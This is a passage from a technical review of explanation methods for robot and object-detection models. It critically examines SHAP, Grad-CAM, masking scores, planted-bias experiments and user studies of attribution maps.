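The masks also have to be large enough. Andres and colleagues slid a square of 32 or 64 pixels across the image, but it hid too little of a person to produce an explanation. The published scores for this method leave out the failed cases, so its good averages are not comparable with those of other methods.

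The 2024 study lists computing time as a limitation but doesn't measure it. Andres and Del Ser report that generating 5,000 random masks took about 78 seconds. The software can reuse these masks for every image, but it has to generate new superpixel masks for each one. Running the detector takes additional time. At 10 milliseconds per pass, 5,000 masked images would add 50 seconds, although the same outputs can be used to explain every box in the frame. These delays are acceptable for investigating an incident but not for a live safety monitor.

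### Finding a planted bias

Researchers rarely know what a detector relies on, so they cannot check whether an explanation map is correct. In the doctoral thesis *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, Hogan (2025) addresses this by deliberately adding a shortcut to the training data. Hogan trains one detector on images with an artificial marker over every car and a control detector on images without markers. Other vehicles, such as vans, have no marker, so the first detector can reliably identify cars by the marker.

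In the thesis, Hogan explains both detectors with KernelSHAP. The method divides the area around one box into superpixels, covers different combinations of them, and scores the detection that best matches the box. Hogan then measures how accurately the SHAP maps identify the marker for several overlap thresholds and three box sizes, and runs deletion and insertion tests.

The control detector is essential because a method that favours the middle of the box may highlight a marker near the middle of a car for that reason alone. If the method highlights the marker for the biased detector but not for the control, the marker's position doesn't explain the result.

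Shapley values suit this problem because the marker and the car's body always appear together in the biased training images, so the detector may have learned to accept either one. If so, removing one region at a time would miss both, while Shapley values would still reveal the marker. However, a compact marker is easier to find than a bias towards a type of road surface or lighting, which would spread over many superpixels. A method that finds markers may not find that kind of bias.

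Hogan also explains boxes that a person drew, which helps with missed objects because they have no detected box to choose. An engineer can outline an overlooked pedestrian as the target to see which regions support even a weak detection there. If no detection ever overlaps the outline, every score is 0 and the map is blank.

A separate chapter of the thesis applies Grad-CAM to YOLOv5 and produces maps for individual bounding boxes. It includes a randomization test and a masking test, which hides the highlighted regions and counts how many boxes of each class still have a match. These tests make the thesis more useful than if it only showed convincing heat maps.

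### A drone that flies from depth images

The 2020 drone navigation study by He and colleagues is an early example of combining image regions and sensor readings in one explanation. The policy receives a depth image and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle to the goal, two speeds and the turning rate. It outputs a forward speed, a climbing speed and a turning rate. After reinforcement learning in a simulated field of stones, the drone reached the goal in about 75% of flights.

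The network averages each channel of its last convolutional layer into one number. It passes these averages and the six readings to the layers that choose the action. DeepSHAP scores all these inputs at once, so an engineer can compare the contribution of an image feature with that of the angle to the goal.

The heat map gives less direct evidence because SHAP-CAM scores whole channels. A bright stone edge on the map therefore does not show that this particular edge caused the turn.

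He and colleagues describe three moments of one flight. At the start, the angle to the goal accounted for most of the right turn, which makes sense because the drone was not yet facing the goal. At time step 53, image features made the drone slow down, climb and turn right, and the map highlighted the left edge of a stone. One channel responded to both edges of the stone and contributed most to slowing down. Another channel responded to the right edge and the free space beyond it and contributed to the right turn. At step 89, image features led to a left turn.

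The written explanations that accompany the maps are easy to misread because they describe the drone's commands relative to a baseline scene with no obstacles and the goal straight ahead. In that scene, the policy commands a speed of 3.71 metres per second and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. "Slow down" just after takeoff therefore means "fly slower than 3.71 metres per second", and flying straight counts as turning left.

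Over 20 flights and 2,858 time steps, the angle to the goal mattered most for turning, and image features for forward speed. This is plausible, but He and colleagues judged their explanations by whether they made sense. They did not test them by covering the stone's edge or changing a reading to see whether the command changed as predicted. They also acknowledge that some explanations make no sense.

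The outdoor flights do not fill this gap. For those flights, He and colleagues trained a new network with trees as obstacles and only two outputs, so the policy they explained was not the one that flew. The real drone avoided a tree and reached its goal, but its commands oscillated. The researchers attribute this to differences between simulation and reality, but they did not draw that diagnosis from the maps.

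### Navigation indoors

Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, explain the actions of an indoor robot that can drive forward, turn left or turn right. They freeze the trained navigation network, attach a small branch to its convolutional layers, and train the branch to predict which action the network will select. They use the average of the branch's feature maps as the explanation, rather than Grad-CAM or SHAP.

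This gives a map in the same forward pass as the action, which suits a moving robot. However, the map only shows which areas help the branch predict the action. The navigation network has its own layers after the branching point and may use other areas to choose the same action. An engineer would have to mask the highlighted furniture and rerun the navigation network to find out.

*Explaining Navigation Decisions*, from 2026, does include such masking tests, though they cover the next movement and not whether the robot arrives.

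### Predicting grasp failures from joint readings

*Comparative Analysis of Post Hoc Explainable Methods for Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction* (Alvanpour, Acun and colleagues, 2025) uses 992,641 simulated grasps by a three-fingered hand to compare a single decision tree with a random forest, which averages 300 trees. Both models predict whether a grasp fails from 18 inputs, the torque and velocity of each of the hand's nine joints. Neither uses images.

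It explains both with LIME, TreeInterpreter and Tree-SHAP. TreeInterpreter follows one grasp down the tree and credits the feature used at each split with the change in the average prediction. Suppose 55% of all training grasps failed, 70% of those with high torque in one joint, and 65% of those that also had low velocity. TreeInterpreter then gives the torque +15 percentage points and the velocity −5. Tree-SHAP uses the structure of the tree to compute Shapley values, which average over the orders in which features can be added, so its scores don't depend on which split comes first.

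All three methods identified the torque in the first joint of fingers 1 and 3 as important. Alvanpour and colleagues find this mechanically plausible because that joint makes first contact with the object. The torque reading may also be a symptom of the object slipping rather than the cause, and the study did not test this by changing the torque in the simulation.

Its main test is whether the methods agree on the order of the three most important inputs. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With three inputs, a tau of about 0.3 means that one pair is in the opposite order. Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter had a median tau of 1 for failures that the forest predicted correctly, but only 0.3 for those it missed. The missed failures made up about a third of all failures in the test set, and they are cases that an engineer would particularly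 want to understand. LIME agreed poorly with both other methods on the forest.

One explanation of the forest took 0.002 seconds with TreeInterpreter, 0.08 seconds with Tree-SHAP and 4.7 seconds with LIME. These figures don't show how fast SHAP would run on camera images, because Tree-SHAP works only on decision trees and had only 18 inputs to score here.

*Optimizing Local Explainability in Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction* (2025) uses the same kind of data but trains the failure predictor to stay close to an interpretable model, then adjusts that model to the cases most similar to the grasp in question. The resulting explanations matched the predictor better than LIME's and were more stable, with little loss of accuracy. But a close match shows only that the explanation imitates the predictor, not that less torque would have saved the grasp.

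### Grasp networks that use images

None of these results applies directly to a network that chooses a grasp from a colour or depth image. Polak's fingertip study comes closer because its network uses images, but that network evaluates an existing grip instead of choosing one.

A grasp network raises the same problem as a detector, because one image contains many possible grasps. If one channel responds to the handles of both the mug and the grey cup, Grad-CAM can highlight both, even when the quality of the chosen grasp depends only on the mug's handle. This happens because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients across the image, which HiResCAM does not do.

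Depth images also need a different baseline. Filling a region of a depth image with mid-grey puts a surface at an arbitrary distance instead of removing the object. If the camera hangs 70 centimetres above the table and the top of the mug is 60 centimetres away, the natural replacement value is 70 centimetres, the depth of the empty table. The engineer can then run the network again to see whether the predicted quality of the same grasp falls, and confirm the result with a real mug whose handle faces away.

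### From a map to a repair

Explanations are most valuable when they lead to a better robot, but much of this research stops before that step. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, report that an earlier review of 25 papers from 2017 to 2019 found disappointingly little testing. The drone study also stops early, ending with heat maps, summary plots and a plan to use the explanations to improve the policy later.

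Hogan's planted marker allows the clearest view of the whole path:

1. **Map:** the biased detector's map highlights the marker on a car.
2. **Diagnosis:** the control detector's map for the same car does not, so the marker matters because of the training data.
3. **Change:** the engineer removes the markers from the training images and trains the detector again. The control is, in effect, this repaired detector.
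4. **Check:** both detectors run on the same validation images, which have no markers.

Hogan knew the fault and had the clean training images from the start, so the experiment tests whether maps can reveal a known bias, not how much they would help an engineer find an unknown one.

Maruyama and colleagues, by contrast, report results before and after a change but do not report an explanation map that led to it. They trained the same kind of navigation network on three types of image in simulation, then drove a real robot ten times with each.

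| Input | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real robot | Collisions on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 46 of 50 | 1 of 10 | 8 |
| Depth | 47 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 5 |
| Segmented into furniture, wall and floor | 45 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 2 |

Switching from colour to segmented images made a difference too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between depth and segmented images could easily be due to chance. Maruyama and colleagues chose segmentation because simulated and real images look different, not because they had seen a reliance on colour or texture in a map.

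If a detector labels a grey cup "mug", an engineer could start by mapping which parts of the image affect the "mug" score for that box. If the map highlights the handle, covering the handle should lower the score, and covering an equally large part of the cup's body should not. The engineer might then add training images of cups with handles. The fix would be supported if the retrained detector mislabelled a smaller share of cups in new scenes than a detector given the same number of randomly chosen extra images, and missed no more mugs than before.

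## Finding reliance on the background in manipulation policies

A manipulation policy can have a fault that causes no errors at all in the scenes where it learned its task. Suppose that in every demonstration the lamp casts the mug's shadow 10 cm to the left of the mug. Let m be the mug's position and h the shadow's, in centimetres from left to right. A policy that reaches for

w · m + (1 − w)(h + 10)

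finds the mug every time, whatever the weight w, because h + 10 always equals m. If someone moves the lamp so that the shadow falls only 4 cm to the left of the mug, the arm reaches 6(1 − w) cm too far to the right. With w = 0.3, it misses by 4.2 cm. The success rate in training cannot reveal w, but the derivatives of the reach with respect to the two positions are 0.3 and 0.7, so an attribution map might.

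A wall texture that appears with only one task can act as a shortcut in the same way. A fixed camera can also create a shortcut, because the policy can then link image positions directly to arm movements.

LIBERO-PRO is a version of the LIBERO benchmark that changes one aspect of the scene or task at a time. Zhao and colleagues report that the VLA model π0.5 succeeded in 92.8% of runs with reworded instructions, 65.8% with new backgrounds, lighting or textures, and only 9.2% when the objects started in different places. The last result looks more like a memorized movement than reliance on the background. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, cite studies in which VLA models kept producing similar movements even with the camera images completely masked. A map for such a policy may have almost no signal, but it will still have bright spots after rescaling.

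### Grad-CAM pictures as support for a new encoder

Several papers that propose a new image encoder or vision module show its Grad-CAM maps highlighting the handled object, alongside maps for older encoders that highlight the background. Lee and colleagues make this comparison for DynaFLIP, an encoder that learns from video how scenes move. They trained a small policy on top of each of seven frozen encoders, then used Grad-CAM to show which image regions influenced how close the policy's action came to the demonstrated one. In the published examples, DynaFLIP's maps concentrate on the objects and the places where the robot touches them.

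DynaFLIP also had the highest average success rate, with 78.9% on the MetaWorld benchmark against 76.0% for the next best encoder, LIV. On the RLBench benchmark, it had 54.0% against 48.6%. These figures are evidence that the encoder helps, but not that it helps because the policy ignores the background. The maps are also hard to compare by eye. LIV is a convolutional network whose last layer has a 7 by 7 grid, while DynaFLIP's transformer divides the same image into 16 by 16 patches. LIV's coarser grid would make its highlights look more spread out even if both policies relied on the same object.

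*Video2Act* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two common image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, with a model that generates video. In its example, a robot passes a block from one hand to the other. The video model's maps stay on the block from frame to frame, even in the view from the moving wrist camera, while the image encoders' maps wander. However, the maps explain each encoder's feature response, not a robot action. A policy could receive features that follow the block perfectly and still base its movements on something else.

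In *FEWT*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a module to the image encoder of a two-armed robot, and the Grad-CAM highlights became more concentrated on the objects. They call Grad-CAM an auxiliary tool that "does not serve as a proof of correct action decision-making". Comparing success rates with and without the module gives stronger evidence that it helps. Adding only this module raised success in the hardest phase of a simulated insertion task from 32% to 58%. The experiment does not show that the module helps by filtering out the background, which is the paper's suggested explanation. Researchers could test this by changing the background and measuring whether the module's advantage grows.

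A clean saliency map does not guarantee a successful policy either. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of summarizing an encoder's last feature maps. One method, spatial softmax, passes on the average position of each channel's activity instead of its strength. On three fairly easy tasks, it gave the cleanest saliency maps and the highest success rate, 90.0% against 81.1% for the next best method. On a fourth task, which involves hanging up a tool precisely, it had the lowest success rate, 4.7% against 7.3% to 8.7% for the others. These differences could be due to chance, but the large advantage had disappeared. Chen and colleagues suspect that the final 3 by 3 grid was too coarse for precise alignment.

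Published pictures may also come from a favourably chosen layer or frame. Fixing the layer in advance and reporting a number for every test frame would remove most of this freedom to choose.

### Measuring the share on the object

Zhao and colleagues report such a number for STAR. Their method carries update directions from earlier layers of a VLA into the last third of its layers, where they found that the influence of the task object fades. They compute gradient saliency for the whole action, take the size of the gradient g(p) at every pixel p, and divide the total on the object by the total over the image:

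object share = Σ g(p) over the object / Σ g(p) over the whole image.

Suppose a small image has 5,000 pixels:

| Region | Pixels | Average gradient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 200 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Robot arm | 800 | 0.125 | 100 |
| Background | 4,000 | 0.045 | 180 |

The mug's share of the gradient is 120/400 = 0.30. A uniform map would give it 200/5,000 = 0.04, so the gradient is strongly concentrated on the mug. The background still has the largest total, even though each of its pixels would look almost black on a heat map.

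If a change to the policy lowers the background's total from 180 to 80, the mug's share rises to 120/300 = 0.40 without the action becoming any more sensitive to the mug. If every gradient shrinks to a hundredth, the share stays the same, even though the policy now hardly responds to the image. The share is therefore most informative when reported with the unscaled totals and the fraction of the image the object covers.

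STAR raised the object share under all five kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO, but the success of π0.5 did not follow the same pattern:

| What changed | Success without STAR (%) | Success with STAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Appearance of objects | 66.2 | 67.0 |
| Starting positions | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Task | 6.8 | 18.8 |
| Background, lighting or textures | 65.8 | 65.0 |

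With 500 runs per row, only the gain on changed tasks is clearly larger than chance would explain. The last row matters most for reliance on the background, and there a higher share on the object brought no benefit. Either the background did not cause these failures, or the share did not measure the part of the reliance that caused them.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a masking test that does not depend on gradients. They replaced the object's pixels with the image's mean colour and measured the relative change in the activations from which the policy computes its action. The change was 0.056 without STAR and 0.087 with it, an increase of 55%. As controls, they masked the same number of scattered pixels or a background rectangle of similar size. Masking the object had 1.81 times the effect of the stronger control without STAR and 1.98 times with it, which implies that the control's effect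 also grew by roughly 40%. STAR therefore mostly made the policy more sensitive to masking in general, and only a small part of the increase was specific to the object.

The attention maps hardly changed, so someone looking only at them would have missed the effect. A real robot that had to put a pear into a bowl succeeded in 17 of 40 attempts without STAR and 19 of 40 with it, which is too close to tell apart.

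### The Interventional Significance Score

Instead of taking gradients, Zhang and colleagues blur whole parts of the image and measure how far the predicted action moves. They call the result the Interventional Significance Score (ISS) and compute it as follows:

1. Query the policy on the original camera images and keep the action a*.
2. Draw N random masks on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, in which each cell stays visible with probability p, and enlarge them to the size of the image.
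3. For each mask, replace the hidden parts with a blurred copy of the same image, which removes detail but keeps the approximate colours.
4. Query the policy again and compute the squared change in the action, δₖ = ‖aₖ − a*‖².
5. Credit δₖ to every location that mask k hid, and average:

S(x) = [1 / (N(1 − p))] Σₖ δₖ (1 − mₖ(x)),

where mₖ(x) is 1 if mask k leaves location x visible and 0 if it hides it.

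To save time, the software can do this for only some frames of a run and interpolate between them. Zhang and colleagues use N = 100 and p = 0.3, so each location should be hidden in about 70 masks. However, their table of settings calls p the "mask ratio", which would mean only 30% of the image is hidden. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which meaning the code uses.

Suppose the action depends only on the mug, and blurring the mug changes the action by a squared distance of 1. The mug's cell has an expected score of 1. A cell on the wall has an expected score of 0.7, although the wall has no effect, because 70% of the masks that hide the wall also hide the mug. Subtracting the average δ over all masks, which is also 0.7, would give 0.3 for the mug and 0 for the wall. Zhang and colleagues leave out this step because it does not alter the ranking, so a score above zero in their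 heat map does not by itself mean that a region matters.

The squared change is also a reliable measure only if there is one right way to move. If blurring a region makes the arm pass an obstacle on the right instead of the left, δ is large even if both routes work. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation. As with Shapley values, the policy's starting noise must stay the same for every mask.

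One explanation took 5.18 seconds, while one inference took 0.079 seconds. That is far too slow for a live display, but explaining 25 frames from a failed run takes only a little over two minutes.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

To turn the heat map into one number, Zhang and colleagues divide each image into three parts: the robot's arm and gripper, the task objects and supporting surfaces such as the table, and everything else. The last part is the nuisance region. It includes walls, reflections and distractor objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the fraction of the highest-scoring locations that lie in the nuisance region:

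NMR@k = (top k% of locations in the nuisance region) / (all top k% of locations).

If 26 patches make up the top 10% and 8 of them are on the wall, NMR@10 is 8/26, or about 0.31. In a demonstration on the project page of *Embodied Interpretability*, NMR@10 averages 0.170 over a whole run.

NMR can stay above zero even for a policy that ignores the background. In the example above, the top 10% of the 49 cells is about five cells, and the mug fills only one. The other four are effectively chosen at random from the cells that share an expected score of 0.7. If half of those cells show the wall, NMR@10 will be around 0.4.

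The ratio therefore depends partly on how much of the image the relevant objects fill. That may be one reason it differed so much between cameras in a jar-closing task. Under four kinds of disturbance, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 for the wrist camera and from 0.24 to 0.56 for the front camera. Reporting the nuisance region's share of each image alongside NMR would make such differences easier to interpret.

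### What a correlation of −0.77 supports

In the study, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks. They then tested it on those tasks and 23 others, with 25 runs per task for each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59.07% of runs on the seen tasks and 24.00% on the unseen ones. Across all 41 tasks, those with a higher NMR tended to have lower success rates (correlation −0.77).

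That figure is for the top 10% of locations, which gave the strongest correlation of the five cut-offs tested (1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%), so it slightly overstates the relationship. The five seeds also add little independent evidence, because success on each task was usually similar across seeds. Even if only the 41 tasks count as separate observations, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.61 to −0.87, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

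Pooling the seen and unseen tasks is a more serious problem. If unfamiliar tasks have both lower success and a higher NMR, success and NMR will correlate even if NMR cannot predict which of the seen tasks will fail. The study's table of success rates allows a rough check. Whether a task was seen correlates with success at about 0.49. A measure that only separated the two groups could not reach 0.77, so NMR must also be related to success within at least one group. Separate correlations for seen and unseen tasks would show how strong that relationship is in each.

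Even a relation within the groups would not show that the background caused the failures. Three of the seen tasks had a success rate of zero: putting a ring on a square peg, placing cups on a holder and sorting shapes. All three need precise alignment and may be hard for reasons unrelated to the wall. Small objects could produce the same pattern, since they are harder to grasp and more of the top 10% falls on the background when objects are small. Failure may also raise NMR, because the wrist camera captures more background when the arm drifts away from the objects.

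The conference summary of *Embodied Interpretability* states that robots that relied more on irrelevant details were less successful in new environments. But the success rates come from tests with new tasks and object positions, not new walls or lighting. A more direct test would change only the nuisance region and check whether success falls most on the tasks with the highest NMR.

In 1,000 episodes, Zhang and colleagues altered the texture of nuisance regions, warped them or hid parts of them, and measured the change in the action rather than success. The change in the ISS map correlated with the change in the action at 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the disturbance. The correlations were 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for token norms, which score each patch by the length of its vector.

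This comparison favours ISS, because ISS is computed from changes in the action. The two alternatives come from the image encoder, before the model combines the image with the instruction, so they cannot be specific to the action. The study did not compare ISS with Grad-CAM or SHAP, so it shows that masking is better than two weak alternatives, but not that an engineer needs ISS instead of, for example, Shapley values over a few regions.

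### Training policies towards relevant regions

If a policy relies on the wrong regions, developers can try to discourage this during training. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, in *AutoFocus-IL*, do so without asking people to mark the relevant regions:

1. A vision-language model looks at sample frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects.
2. An object detector finds these objects in every frame, and the software tracks them over time.
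3. The vision-language model selects the objects that matter for the demonstrated action.
4. The software draws a soft spot around each selected object, with fainter and wider spots for its positions in the last few frames. This gives a map g with values from 0 to 1.
5. Training adds a penalty for activity outside these spots:

L = L_imitation + λ ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖.

Here ψ contains the activations of the last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image. The operator ⊙ multiplies matching positions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An activation of 3 on the wall, where g = 0, contributes 9. The same activation on the mug, where g might be 0.9, contributes 0.9. The map g is used only during training, as a target, and does not explain what the policy uses.

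Gong and colleagues tested the method on a real arm and in the driving simulator CARLA. For the arm, they trained separate policies for scenes with and without distractor objects in the background. In CARLA, they planted a shortcut by adding icons to the top of each frame to show the previous steering, throttle and braking. They measured driving with a score that combines progress, safety and efficiency.

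| Test | Ordinary imitation | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a carrot | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lift a carrot, with distractors | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pull a pot | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pull a pot, with distractors | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Driving score, familiar routes | 47.8 | 62.4 |
| Driving score, familiar routes with icons | 32.8 | 44.7 |
| Driving score, new routes | 12.2 | 30.2 |
| Driving score, new routes with icons | 8.8 | 26.8 |

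Across all four arm tests, successes rose from 8 to 28 out of 40 attempts, far more than chance would explain. In CARLA, AutoFocus-IL also scored higher than six methods that use recordings of where people looked.

The icons are a known shortcut, so they allow a more specific check. On familiar routes, they lowered the score by 15.1 points with ordinary imitation and by 17.6 points with AutoFocus-IL. On new routes, both lost about 3.4 points, although this was a much smaller share of AutoFocus-IL's score. AutoFocus-IL clearly improved driving overall, but the evidence that it stopped the policy from using the icons is weaker. The policy may still use them because a cell in a late layer of a convolutional network draws on pixels well outside its own square, so information about an icon can reach cells that the penalty does not cover.

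A Grad-CAM map of the trained policy's last layer is no longer an independent test, because training has pushed that layer's activity towards the objects. The map will tend to highlight them whether or not the policy still uses the background. Changing the background and running the robot again avoids this problem.

Gong and colleagues applied the penalty only to convolutional policies. It would need a different form for the transformers in most VLA models.

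### When the background is legitimate evidence

All these measures require someone to decide in advance which regions are irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues call any dependence on their nuisance region a "causal hallucination", but the term is only accurate if the region contains nothing the robot needs. A wall can limit how far the robot's elbow may swing. An object the instruction does not mention may be an obstacle, like the bottle that GRAF-VLA highlighted. A robot whose camera moves can use the edge of a shelf to help work out where the camera is.

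The relevant objects can also change during a task. A sink is background while the robot looks for a plate and becomes the target once the plate is in the gripper. In driving, a pedestrian on the pavement usually does not affect the right action, but one who steps into the road does. AutoFocus-IL queries the vision-language model again only when an object appears or disappears, so it could miss the pedestrian stepping into the road.

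Two kinds of change to the scene help distinguish useful evidence from a shortcut. The first, such as repainting the wall or moving the lamp, leaves the correct action the same, so a sound policy should still complete the task. The second changes the correct action, for example by moving the wall into the arm's path, and the policy should respond to it. If the robot fails after the repainting, it was relying on the wall's appearance. If it also avoids the wall when the wall moves, the engineer should remove the dependence on colour without training the policy to ignore walls.

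Whether reliance on the background is a fault can depend on where the robot will work. For example, a policy might use the gripper's shadow on the table to estimate the gripper's height, which works as long as the lamp stays in place. In a factory cell with fixed lighting, an engineer might accept this and list the lamp as part of the set-up. In a home, where people move lamps and open curtains, the same reliance is a fault.

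## Showing attribution maps to operators and engineers

An attribution map has an effect only when someone acts on it, such as an engineer who retrains the policy or an operator who stops the robot. User studies measure whether people like the map or trust the model more because of it, whether they predict the model's behaviour more accurately, and whether they notice faults they would otherwise have missed. People can like a map or trust the model more without getting better at predicting its behaviour or noticing its faults.

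### Liking and trust

Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, used both methods to explain a network that names the LEGO bricks in a photograph. Ten participants each compared ten pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from LIME, and chose the map that made them trust the network more. They did not know which method had made which map, or what the network had predicted. On average, 80% chose Grad-CAM.

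This is evidence of a preference only. Without the prediction, participants could not check whether either map fitted it, and the network had not earned much trust. It was right about 84.71% of its present-or-absent labels, but no photograph contained more than 10 of the 85 brick types, so answering "absent" every time would have scored at least 88%. (Training had deliberately penalized missed bricks more than false alarms.)

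Maps can also make wrong answers convincing. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed 50 people bird photographs, each with one prediction and its Grad-CAM map but no species names. Participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Across all the explanation methods in the study, participants still wanted 6.2% higher accuracy for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones before they would switch to a model without explanations.

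Robot studies also often collect only ratings. In *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation*, Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues (2025) asked people online to rate how an iCub robot explained its guesses about whom a speaker was addressing. Satisfaction averaged 5.26 for spoken explanations, 5.03 for graphics on a screen and 4.30 for the robot's own expressive signals, but these ratings do not show whether anyone understood the robot better.

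The policy with the more sensible-looking saliency maps may not be the better one. In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026), policies that used past observations coped better with changed backgrounds than a policy without memory, but their saliency maps looked less sensible to the researchers.

### Predicting what the model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether attribution maps help people learn to predict a model's outputs. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice. While studying, some saw attribution maps, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of what stands out to the human eye, which did not depend on the model. Each condition had about 30 people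 per task. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

| Maps during study | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient saliency | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

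Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with leaves. A coarse map probably suits a large cue such as snow, and a finer one suits leaf veins.

No method helped with the fox task, where the model misclassified half of the images. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output but not what the model detects there. Across their tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. Similarly, in the wrong-cup failure, a map highlighting the handle would not show whether its shape, colour or position mattered.

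Scores on the deletion test did not predict which maps helped people. Faithfulness and usefulness therefore need separate tests.

### A navigating robot in virtual reality

de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, showed people a robot's attributions while it drove. The robot perceives by lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and has no camera. Its policy receives 15 distance readings and the position of the goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate.

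At every time step, the software computes the gradient of the forward speed with respect to each reading, takes the absolute value and rescales the results to scores from 0 to 1. Each object gets the highest score among the rays that hit it. The headset shows a white outline around each object, with a thicker outline for a higher score.

Twenty-four participants saw all four combinations of outlines on or off and lidar rays visible or hidden, with 12 scenes for each. In every scene the robot drove for three seconds and stopped. The participant then ranked five objects by their importance to the robot.

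Agreement with the correct order, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them, a statistically significant difference. If ties are ignored, participants put about 7.6 of the ten pairs of objects in the right order with the outlines and 7.1 without them. Showing the lidar rays had no significant effect on the ranking.

However, the order used to score people's answers came from the same attribution scores that set the thickness of the outlines. The task therefore tested how well people read the display, not whether they knew what the robot depended on. Nobody moved an object to see whether the robot's speed changed. The score of 0.42 without outlines suggests that people can guess much of the order from cues such as distance, which several described using.

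Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's processing. The average was 4.6 with neither display, 5.5 with outlines, 5.5 with lidar rays and 5.6 with both. The rays raised people's sense of understanding as much as the outlines did, but did not significantly improve their rankings. Neither display had a significant effect on answers to a question about trust.

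### Finding a fault

The simplest fault to look for is a single wrong answer, but in another test by Kim and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps helped people least when the model was wrong. Participants saw maps for four possible bird species and had to pick the correct species. They succeeded in 71.2% of cases when the model was right, but in only 26.4% when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

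In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one other aid. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because of deliberate, barely visible changes to the image. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

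| Further aid | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation (the few pixels that best preserve the score) | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Showing Grad-CAM maps with the confidence score helped little more than showing the score alone. Heat maps raised accuracy on everyday images from 84.8% to as much as 88.8% when Nguyen and colleagues left out the manipulated images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. But one of the maps that helped was made without the classifier, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than explaining the model. The researchers had dropped gradient saliency, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot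 because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

A model's reliance on a spurious cue is harder to find than a wrong label. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training images, such as a hospital tag on the X-rays of one age group. They compared gradient saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The structural similarity for models that relied on the tag was 0.65 on hand X-rays and 0.71 on dog photographs, compared with 0.56 and 0.76 for clean models shown the same tagged images. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used it. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps mostly failed to highlight it, even for models that relied on it (similarity was 0.21 on hand X-rays).

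In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had heard about possible cues. The maps may have made people more hesitant, but they did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when participants knew about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class responds to a concept the user supplies.

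*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. But its score rates the explanations themselves, and a person may overlook a difference that a calculation can detect. An engineer should first list suspected shortcuts, then compare maps from the suspect model and a clean one, as Hogan did with the planted marker on cars.

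Two robot studies that did not use attribution maps offer better ways to measure these outcomes. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) taught people two robot policies and asked them to predict the robot's actions in environments they had not seen. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), participants gave instructions to a robot that sometimes failed by design, and said "stop" when they noticed an error. A test for the robot arm could mix correct grasps with grasps of the wrong cup, give only half the operators a map, and count timely stops and false alarms.

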